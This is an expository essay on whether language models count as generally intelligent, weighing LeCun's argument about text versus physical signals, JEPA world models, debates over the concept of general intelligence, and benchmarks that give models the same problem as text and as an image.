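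Real signals cause trouble for three reasons. They are continuous, so a ladder can lean at any angle, whereas a chess piece stands on a particular square. They are high-dimensional, meaning a single camera frame contains a huge number of separate values. They are also noisy, so two photographs of the same motionless ladder differ slightly in almost every pixel.

Part of LeCun's evidence is how quickly people learn physical tasks. In September he told a computer vision conference that a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Companies have billions of hours of driving data, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks. According to an edited Chinese transcript, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he also cited Moravec's paradox, a 1988 observation that computers manage calculus and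 chess more easily than things any animal can do.

The 20 hours leave out the 17 years the teenager had already spent watching things move. LeCun would say this is his point, since those years taught the teenager how the world works. But then a language model's pretraining should be left out too when someone measures how fast it learns. The example is also weak evidence about text, because self-driving systems learn mainly from cameras and other sensors. If anything, it suggests that adding a lot of sensor data to a model doesn't solve the problem.

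LeCun also compares the amount of data that children and models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second:

$$2 \times 10^{6} \text{ fibres} \times 1 \text{ byte/s} \times 5.8 \times 10^{7} \text{ s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

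The public text on the internet is about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, also close to $10^{14}$ bytes. A person would need about 400,000 years to read it. By this count, a small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read. In an interview that 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November, LeCun again concluded that text alone is not enough.

The calculation compares the bytes of visual data a child receives with the bytes of text a model trains on, but bytes measure the size of a recording, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child's view of the kitchen hardly changes from one second to the next, while a textbook author picks each sentence for what it adds. A child born completely blind receives none of these visual bytes and still grows up generally intelligent, although touch and hearing may teach much of the same physics. The figures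 do show that language models learn inefficiently, since their training text would take a person 400,000 years to read, and people learn to hold a conversation from far less language.

LeCun's other complaint is about planning. A program can solve a problem by search, which means generating possible answers and checking which ones work. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says that a pure language model just produces one token after another, without searching. Newer systems write out long chains of reasoning, or produce many answers and have a second network choose among them. He considers this a very primitive kind of search. He also argues that search should use an abstract representation of the situation rather than words, as he thinks it does in people. Someone planning a trip to Paris, for example, starts with the large steps and never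 plans individual muscle movements.

Searching in words was evidently good enough for the Navier–Stokes proof. LeCun could reply that mathematics is one of his two exceptions. But the proof counts against another claim he made in that conversation, that developers must train a language model for every situation it may meet, because nobody could have trained a model on the answer to an unsolved problem.

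### Older versions of the argument

The worry that written symbols leave out something essential is much older than language models. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering into the fall, along a curve that depends on their lean and the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it doesn't teach anyone to ride. By this reasoning, a model trained on text would learn the rule without acquiring the skill.

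Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, criticised the AI programs of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Their engineers assumed that intelligence could be turned into explicit rules that operate on separate facts. Dreyfus answered that people rely on their bodies and on a sense of what matters in a situation, and that a rule for deciding what matters would need another rule to say when it applies. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows, so this objection applies less directly to today's models. But his doubt that a situation can always be broken down into a list of facts still applies to a user's prompt.

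In his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary with no pictures. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad's remedy was to connect some basic symbols to things through the senses. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can then understand "zebra" from a description. This is fairly good news for multimodal models, because it suggests that a little sensory grounding could make a lot of text meaningful.

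The philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun applied these themes to language models in their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*. They argued that language can convey information in highly compressed form because speaker and listener already share an unstated understanding of the world. In their view, a system trained only on language would acquire a shallow version of that understanding, no matter how long it trained.

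### Predicting a token and predicting a frame

LeCun's technical explanation of why predicting the next item works for text but not for raw video is that there are few possible next tokens and far too many possible next frames. A typical vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens. The network computes a score $s_i$ for each one, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

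With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With 100,000 tokens, the sum in the denominator has 100,000 terms, which a computer can easily add.

A small video frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each value can take 256 levels, there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible frames, or about $10^{362{,}500}$. No computer could score every frame and add up the scores. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun calls a probability distribution over all possible frames "mathematically intractable".

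This claim is slightly too strong, because a network can assign a probability to a frame without listing every possible frame. A language model does the same for a page of text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, one after another, and this method also works for images. PixelRNN, which DeepMind researchers published in 2016, predicted an image one colour value at a time, with 256 options at each step. The more important question is whether learning to do this teaches a network anything useful about the world.

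LeCun's example is a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when released, but not in which direction. Suppose that it is equally likely to fall left or right, and that a network must produce one picture of the result. A certain pixel on the left will be black (1) if the pen falls left and white (0) if it falls right. If the training penalty is the squared error, a guess of $v$ has an expected penalty of

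$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2,$$

which is lowest at $v = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The best possible guess is therefore a grey smudge on both sides, showing a pen that fell in two directions at once.

A network that outputs probabilities, or picks one outcome at random, avoids the smudge, but the detail a person cares about, which way the pen fell, hardly affects its penalty. If camera noise adds just one bit of unavoidable uncertainty to each colour value, the noise accounts for about 150,000 bits of the penalty, while knowing the direction of the fall would save one. LeCun told Gamble that he spent the first ten years of his work on video "essentially failing" because he was trying to predict pixels.

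Video generators produce output that looks right anyway, and LeCun said at RAISE that they do so by inventing plausible details. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes one of the more ambitious recent systems, a generative model trained on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes together. The model produces up to a minute of high-resolution video and reconstructs real places from photographs, and the company reports that it keeps improving with more computing power. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark, also at RAISE, that generative models don't work in the real world. But they don't show whether such a model can predict what a particular ladder is about to do, since a convincing video of a ladder need not match any actual one.

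### JEPA

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a network represents an input. Training on video goes roughly like this:

1. The software splits a clip into a part that the network will see, $x$, and a part that it must predict, $y$, such as the next second.
2. An encoder network turns $x$ into an embedding. A second encoder, often a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for $y$.
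3. A predictor network takes the embedding of $x$ and guesses the embedding of $y$.
4. The software measures how far the guess is from the actual embedding of $y$ and adjusts the weights to shrink the distance.

Using the notation of *MA-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to groups of agents, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(P_\theta(E_\phi(x)),\; E_{\bar\phi}(y)\big),$$

where $E_\phi$ and $E_{\bar\phi}$ are the two encoders, $P_\theta$ is the predictor and $D$ is a measure of distance. No pixels appear on either side of the comparison. Since nobody can predict which way the pen will fall, the encoder can reduce the penalty by leaving the direction out of the embedding and keeping the fact that the pen is down. If the direction matters, the predictor can take an extra variable whose different values stand for different outcomes, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026)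 explains.

The encoder could also produce the same numbers for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the embeddings would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is a second penalty that pushes the embeddings of different clips to spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud. Identical embeddings form a single point, so they incur a high penalty.

For planning, the predictor also takes an action as input. The software encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal, tries out sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. This makes the system a world model as LeCun defined it in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), because it predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action.

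JEPA has had some success with robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system that learned from internet video and 62 hours of robot footage, then planned how a robot arm should grasp and move objects in new places, given intermediate goals. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a newer version with a success rate of 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%.

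Some evidence also supports the reasoning behind the design. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, found that predicting embeddings held up better than predicting the input itself when observations were unpredictable, as one would expect from the pen example. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), cites evidence that prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes a video model's internal representations informative about actions. But it notes that a JEPA that assigns probabilities to several possible futures exists only in theory and toy experiments.

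The most direct comparison with language models is a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October, which Cadot (2026) reports on in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. They say that a small model with the right training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. However, Tech Times described a benchmark from LeCun's own circle on which current world models proved brittle. As of June, AMI had no product.

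None of these systems can draft a contract or prove a theorem. They support LeCun's view of how to learn from video, but are much weaker evidence about what language models can't do. The two approaches are also quite easy to combine. The V-JEPA 2 team connected its video encoder to a language model that answers questions about clips. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on a method that trains a language model on next-token prediction and a JEPA penalty at the same time.

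### The argument in premises

LeCun gives talks, not formal proofs, but his case amounts to something like this:

1. Language models learn by predicting sequences of discrete symbols.
2. Such learning is enough for code and mathematics, where manipulating symbols leads to the answer.
3. It is not enough for the physical world, whose signals are continuous, high-dimensional and noisy.
4. Acting intelligently in the physical world requires predicting the consequences of actions.
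5. A general intelligence must be able to act intelligently in the physical world.
6. Therefore language models are capable in symbolic domains but not generally intelligent, and more text will not change this.

LeCun would probably write "human-level" in place of "general", because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too.

Premise 1 was true of the first language models, but the leading ones now also take in images. LeCun replies that cutting video into squares, treating each square like a word and predicting the next few frames "doesn't work that well". But many multimodal models never predict frames. They take in a picture and training scores them only on the text they produce, so the enormous number of possible frames is no obstacle. If the text that goes with a picture is "a man on a ladder", though, training doesn't reward the network for recording how the ladder sways. Multimodal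 input therefore refutes the premise as stated but leaves a weaker one, that these models learn about pictures mainly through what people have written about them. Even the weaker premise doesn't apply to a model like Atlas, which also learns to generate video.

Premise 2 explains too little of what language models can do. LeCun told Gamble that he believes in them for two domains, coding and mathematics. But they also translate poems, draft contracts and explain jokes, and it is hard to see how anyone could do these things by rewriting symbols according to rules. If that is possible, symbol manipulation covers far more of human thought than LeCun allows. The models may also do well at code and mathematics because answers in these domains can be checked automatically, rather than because they are symbolic. LeCun himself points out to Manyika that a system can run programs and check proofs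 without asking a person, which makes training much easier.

Another explanation for the successes, from Roitblat (2025), is that people do most of the work. They turn a messy situation into a well-structured problem, design the model and prepare the data, so the model has only simple computations left to do. This is partly right, since mathematicians, not a model, worked out how to state the Navier–Stokes problem. But stating it was hardly most of the work, because the statement had been public for years and nobody could solve it.

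Premise 3 has decent evidence as a claim about learning from raw video by predicting every pixel. It needs another step as a claim about knowing the physical world, because a model might learn a lot of physics without processing raw signals. For example, engineers have written down how ladders slip and how much friction different floors provide. Polanyi's example of the cyclist suggests that knowing such descriptions isn't the same as having a skill, but they may be enough to answer a question about ladders correctly.

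LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting what their actions will lead to, but at Brown he made the weaker claim that "almost none" of today's AI agents can. The stronger claim is false if an answer in words counts as a prediction, because a language model can say that a glass pushed off a table will fall and probably break. A model can also do without prediction where mistakes are easy to undo. A programming agent that can't foresee whether a change will break the software can run the tests and reverse the change, but the operator of a chemical plant can't work that way. Premise 4 is therefore most convincing for the factories and hospitals that AMI wants as customers, and least convincing for the office work that language models already do.

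Premise 5 treats moving things and understanding how they move as one ability. Hawking lost the ability to move things but still understood how they move. LeCun's definition of intelligence requires only the understanding, since The Decoder reports that he defines it as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which a paralysed person can do. LeCun's favourite examples, such as cats and dishwashers, involve both abilities, so a robot might fail because of its hands. He replied in the September talk that engineers can already build robots with a cat's physical abilities but can't build the intelligence to use them.

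General intelligence doesn't require a working body. Whether it requires a grasp of everyday physics depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues assume it means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and judging a wobbly ladder is one of those tasks. Under that definition, failing at this one task would not disqualify a model, but failing at every task of this kind would be much more serious.

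### Three different claims about text

The claim that language models only work on text can mean three things, and LeCun's remarks support each of them at different times. First, it can mean that models do well only when someone gives them the problem in writing, which fits his comment that they are useless on sensor data. Second, it can mean that they do well only in fields that people have already recorded extensively in text. He comes close to this when he tells Manyika that a model can look brilliant until someone asks a version of a question that was missing from its training. Third, it can mean that they do well only where manipulating symbols is enough to reach the answer, which is what he told Gamble about code and mathematics.

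The readings are easy to confuse because code passes all three tests. Other problems pull them apart:

| Problem | Input reading | Training reading | Reasoning reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chess problem, shown only as a photograph | Model fails | Model may succeed | Model may succeed |
| A newly invented board game, with complete written rules | Model may succeed | Model fails | Model may succeed |
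| A written description of a wobbling ladder, detailed enough for a builder to judge whether it is safe | Model may succeed | Model may succeed | Model fails |

On each reading, models do well *only* under some condition. Reliable success without that condition refutes the reading, but failure when the condition is met does not.

The strict input reading, that models are competent only when a problem is given to them as text, looks doubtful given how well Astra reads printed sheet music. A softer version says that models do worse with pictures than with the same problem in text. To test it, researchers have to check that the model can make out the picture. If a model misplaces a bishop when listing the pieces in a picture of a chessboard, it has misread the picture, and its bad move isn't evidence about how well it plays chess.

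The view that language models succeed only on problems resembling their training data is hard to test, because it is hard to find a problem that is really new. An invented board game may turn out to be draughts with different names, and success at it would then prove little. Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games count against this view to the extent that those games differ from anything in its training data.

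The reasoning reading is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to refute. If a model gets the ladder problem right, a defender can always say that symbol manipulation must have been enough for that problem after all, and the claim then rules out nothing. For the claim to be worth testing, its defenders have to say in advance which problems models will fail on. Any test also needs a rule about tools, because a language model that writes and runs a physics simulation to find out whether the ladder slips has solved a physical problem by writing code, which LeCun already agrees language models do well.

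## Views that reject a yes-or-no answer

Yann LeCun denies that either language models or people are generally intelligent. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. If LeCun is right about people, "no" is the correct answer for language models, but it doesn't distinguish them from anything else. Other researchers reject a yes-or-no answer because they think intelligence has no single scale, think generality comes in degrees, or want to drop the term "general intelligence".

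### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

LeCun says that people feel their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive the problems they are unable to solve. He gives the example of chess, where playing well means looking ahead through a branching tree of possible moves, and human memory can hold very little of that tree. He held this view well before the current models existed. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but not general intelligence.

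Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, give a fuller version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and that people think he is because they compare him with other people. In their view, evolution made humans excellent at what survival required, such as moving around and making sense of what they see, and left them poor at most other things.

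Hassabis thinks LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says that human brains and the large networks behind today's AI are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a real computer can. He also uses the chess example to support his own view, saying it is amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

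The point about inventions is hard to answer because human abilities reach far beyond the tasks that evolution selected for. People can design aircraft, for example, though no hunter-gatherer needed to do so to survive. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people do these things badly by some absolute standard, but that would not show that people are unable to do them.

### What a system could learn, and what it has time to learn

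The point about Turing machines is weaker, because it ignores limits on time and data. Take an invented rule that looks at a number of yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to learn it is to see every combination of facts. At one combination per second, this takes:

| Yes-or-no facts | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
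| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years |

A learner with unlimited time and memory can master all three rules. A person could learn the first and might spend a working life on the second, but the third would take more than twice the age of the universe.

Averaged over all possible rules, every learner is right exactly half the time on combinations it hasn't seen, no matter how many others it has seen. This is because for every rule that makes its guess about an unseen case correct, another rule fits everything seen so far and makes the guess wrong. This result is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues use to argue that no system can be good at everything.

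The theorems are weaker evidence against generality than they sound. Nearly all possible rules have no pattern, and nobody needs to learn them. The problems people care about usually have some structure; for example, one ladder behaves much like another. A system that quickly learned every problem of this kind would still fail on nearly all possible rules, but it would be odd to call it narrow for that reason.

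Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Given unlimited time, a short program could learn almost anything by trying every possible program, shortest first, until one reproduces the examples. Hassabis himself doesn't treat the ability to learn in principle as enough. At Davos in January 2026, a month after the exchange with LeCun, he said that today's AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune.

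Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition, and object mainly to his calling such a system general. But their own goal is a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. This goal is about as general as anything critics have asked for. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

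If no intelligence is general, LeCun can't fault language models for lacking generality. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend specialisation, saying that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. Critics who call language models narrow can still argue that the models may learn new tasks more slowly than people do, or learn only certain kinds. LeCun seems to have this in mind in a LinkedIn post quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, where he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget, saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Researchers can test for such differences by giving people and models the same unfamiliar tasks and measuring how much practice each needs.

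### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to ranking minds at all. They call the usual picture the linear model, which places every intelligent being on one scale, with narrow AI below people, AGI level with them and superintelligence above. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. Someone who predicts an exponential explosion of intelligence also relies on the linear model, because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow.

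In one nonlinear model, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system can do very well with some of the many possible goals and environments and very badly with others. Giving it a single score means deciding how much each one counts, and equally reasonable choices can reverse which system scores higher. Suppose a person scores 60 in mathematics and 90 in housework, while a model scores 98 and 20. If the two count equally, the person scores higher, by 75 to 59. If mathematics counts for 80%, the model does, by 82.4 to 66.

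Some comparisons give the same result however the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. A person and a model are much harder to rank, since each is far ahead of the other on some abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses resembles the typical human one, and strange if it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, and to make mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their main example is image-recognition programs, which mislabel photographs that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the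 programs understood nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence.

A bizarre failure on one or a few tasks is therefore poor evidence against a system's general intelligence, just as a high IQ score is poor evidence for it. In people, skill at IQ puzzles may go along with other abilities, but nobody can assume that it does in a machine.

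This considerably weakens the argument from Toby Walsh's prediction about eight-year-olds and Astra. It doesn't refute LeCun's argument, which is about a whole region of tasks, including those involving ladders, dishwashers and most other things that people do with their hands and eyes. Failure throughout that region would be a serious limit even in the nonlinear model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that today's chatbots are arguably still considerably narrower than humans, depending on how one divides up the tasks. They would reject only the inference that chatbots are therefore not generally intelligent, because people also fail at whole classes of tasks, such as sensing electric fields in water.

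### Whether models fit on one scale

The best objection to the nonlinear model is that a language model's score in mathematics predicts its scores in other areas quite well, which would not happen if abilities were largely independent. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks. The single weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation accounted for 90% of it, compared with the 40 to 60% typical for people. Krakauer concludes that the models have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense of the term.

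Krakauer also explains why the figure may be inflated. Early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, so scores rise together even if the abilities have little to do with each other. Models also train on much the same text. On a set of four benchmarks, the share of variation in scores captured by one sum fell from 92% to 64% once models trained for long reasoning arrived in late 2024, but these figures come from only eight and four models, respectively. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found signs of a second, much smaller dimension. Models that score high on it do well at acting as agents and worse at vision and perhaps mathematics.

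The choice of tests greatly affects how many dimensions an analysis finds in models' performance. *CogBattery* (2026) reports on 54 models that took tasks designed for human psychology. A single combined score captured only 39% of the variation in their results, and the analysis found two dimensions. The same kind of analysis found one dimension when it used only the 12 key measures.

This method can't detect a weakness that all models share. If every model scored zero at judging ladders, the scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything. A single scale can therefore rank the models accurately without showing the largest difference between them and people.

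Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks shared one general factor. They also gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tests that psychologists use on patients. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain any. Eleven people did well from memory and almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models had the full record all along, but several still did very badly when they saw the boxes only in pictures, so their difficulty was in using information they already had.

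Another test requires the player to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. When the cards came as pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to a rule that had already failed.

Eleven people is a small group, and newer models may behave differently. But the results fit the view that a single scale is good enough for comparing language models with each other and misleading for comparing them with people. Calling a model generally intelligent usually involves comparing it with people.

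### Degrees of generality

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, argues that language models are more general than earlier programs, which predicted house prices or played a single game, but far less general than people. He writes that even after training on the whole public web, a model struggles to adopt certain writing styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably. Developers have to add many skills one field at a time. People can generalise to a much wider range of tasks after seeing vastly less text and practising far less.

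Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that the website example is becoming dated. The writing-style example is more interesting for the narrowness argument, because both the input and the output of style imitation are text. If models are bad at it, the cause can't be that the problem is hard to put into text.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a related pattern in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She calls models jagged because they do very well on some problems but fail on others that look nearly the same. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Several models did much worse on problems with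 such additions than on the originals.

Mitchell also explains how a high score can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier ones. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because doctors often included one when photographing malignant lesions.

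These are older systems, and Astra's FrontierMath score makes it hard to believe that Astra would fail the kiwi problem. Mitchell argues that the score alone doesn't rule this out. Her claim that skill at one problem is a poor guide to skill at a similar one is compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks, because a benchmark score is an average over many problems. Two averages can rise together across models while each model still fails unpredictably on individual questions. A theory that attributes failures to the absence of text also has trouble explaining failures on the kiwi problem, as it does with Ng's editors, since both versions of the problem are written out in full.

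Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to the linear model also applies here. To say that a language model is less general than a person, Ng needs some way of weighing the dozens of languages it can write in against the websites it can't use. His comparison of how much experience each needs is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a complete list of human abilities. Chollet and LeCun want to measure roughly the same thing.

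Mitchell also discusses a proposal by other scholars to stop thinking of language models as individual minds and compare them instead to writing, libraries and markets, technologies that give people access to what others have learned. On this view, asking whether a model is generally intelligent makes no more sense than asking whether a library is. The comparison explains why models can provide so much information about fields that people have written about. It explains the Navier–Stokes proof less well, because the proof was not in anything people had already written.

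### Dropping the term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender want people to stop taking the idea of AGI seriously. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of whoever offers them. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to build AGI, said that he had no short definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI did define it precisely, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is based on profit rather than ability, so a narrow but very popular program could qualify as AGI.

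Hanna and Bender's larger, political complaint is that talk of AGI lets executives collect private and public money while avoiding responsibility for present problems. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had just passed. They advise readers to ask, when someone invokes AGI, which social or political problems that person is trying to hide.

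General intelligence has several precise definitions. Krakauer points out that psychologists have had a statistical one since 1904, and Legg and Hutter wrote theirs as a formula. But executives rarely say which definition they mean. A definition can be sound even if the person offering it stands to profit. Still, the one Krakauer cites doesn't justify the announcements of September 2026, because correlated test scores are a long way from what most people would understand by "AGI has arrived".

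Dropping the term AGI wouldn't end the dispute about language models. Hanna and Bender themselves describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, and doubt that this amounts to being able to do science or repair social services. This is the narrowness argument made without the term, and it is open to the same reply, that predicting words well may require learning about much else.

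LeCun's argument also depends little on the term "general intelligence." He makes his claims about symbols and sensor signals without using it, and researchers can test them by giving a model the same chess position as a line of FEN text and as a photograph, or by asking it to judge from a video whether a ladder is about to slip.

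## The same problem given as text and as an image

Researchers test whether language models do well only with written problems by giving the same model the same problem twice, once as text and once as a picture. If the model does much worse with the picture, the format must be responsible, because the problem hasn't changed.

It is hard to tell why the form matters, because the model may misread the picture, or read it correctly and then reason badly about it. The picture may also leave out something that the text includes.

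### One chess position in two forms

The following line, from *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), records a game in which both sides have moved the king's pawn two squares and White has brought out a knight:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

Suppose the question is which black pawn White threatens to capture. The answer is the pawn on e5, because the white knight attacks it and no black piece defends it.

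A model given the text first has to locate the two pieces. The rows are listed from 8 down to 1, so `4p3` is row 5, and the four empty squares put the pawn on e, the fifth file. Similarly, `5N2` is row 3, with the knight on f, the sixth file. The model can then use its knowledge of chess to work out that the knight can jump one file left and two rows up, from f3 to e5.

The easiest mistake here is to miscount, because the model receives the line as tokens, which can each cover more than one letter. Tang and colleagues found that models often treat two neighbouring pawns, `PP`, as a single token. To place the rest of the row correctly, a model must have learned that this token covers two squares.

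A model given a picture of a chessboard has to recognise the pieces by their shapes. The boards in SEAM are 400 pixels wide, so an encoder with 16-pixel patches would cut each one into 625 patches that don't line up with the squares. A knight would span several patches, and the model might mistake it for a bishop or place it one file too far to the right. The picture also doesn't show who may still castle. Tang and colleagues turn the board around when Black is to move, and say that the remaining omissions affect only a very small minority of questions.

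A model that has read a chess position correctly faces the same problem whether the position came as text or as an image, but it can still make a mistake in writing down its move. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models read positions in FEN, a text notation, and tried to propose the strongest move. Claude Opus broke the rules of chess notation in 14.4% of its answers, and GPT-5, with a moderate amount of reasoning, did so in 0.07%. A tester who sees only the final answer can't always tell a notation error from a misread board or a bad choice of move.

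### The first comparisons

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, algorithms and chess, each given as one picture and in one or more text forms. Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 points lower on pictures than on text, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 lower and Gemini 1.0 Pro 14.9 lower.

These gaps are somewhat inflated, because Fu and colleagues compared the pictures with whichever text form gave the best score, and some text forms make the question easier. For example, one task asks how many times a graph made of straight pieces bends. A person can see this at a glance, while the code for the graph lists the pieces one by one. GPT-4 Turbo was right 96.1% of the time from the code and 5.9% from the picture. Guessing would have scored 50%, because there were only two possible answers.

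How a problem is written as text could matter more than whether it is given as text or as a picture. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked who won a finished chess game, it was right 85.7% of the time from the list of moves, 50.4% from the final position in FEN, a text notation, and 54.3% from a picture of that position. The list of moves contains more information than the final position, so the fairer comparison is between FEN and the picture, and the model did slightly better with the picture.

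No model solved more than 4.5% of the chess puzzles in any form, so those results can't be used to compare text with images. Newer models are far better at such puzzles. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 96% on checkmates in two moves and 88% on forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

### SEAM

SEAM has 16 tasks, four each in chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, with 200 questions per task. In chess, the model finds forks, picks the one legal move among four, solves easy puzzles and judges who is ahead. The chemistry tasks include counting carbon atoms and choosing the right description of a molecule. In music, the model counts notes and measures, finds rhythms and identifies the form of a piece. The graph theory tasks involve loops and routes. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

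Tang and colleagues gave each model every question as text, as a picture, and as both together. They used pictures such as molecule drawings, which show atoms and bonds through lines and positions. They avoided screenshots of text because a model can solve those by recognising the letters.

| Model | Text | Image | Both | Same answer from text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
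| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 83.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7% | 57.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.8% | 54.5% | 80.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 34.7% |

Eighteen of the 21 models scored higher on text than on images. The three exceptions, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored so close to chance that their advantage on images means little.

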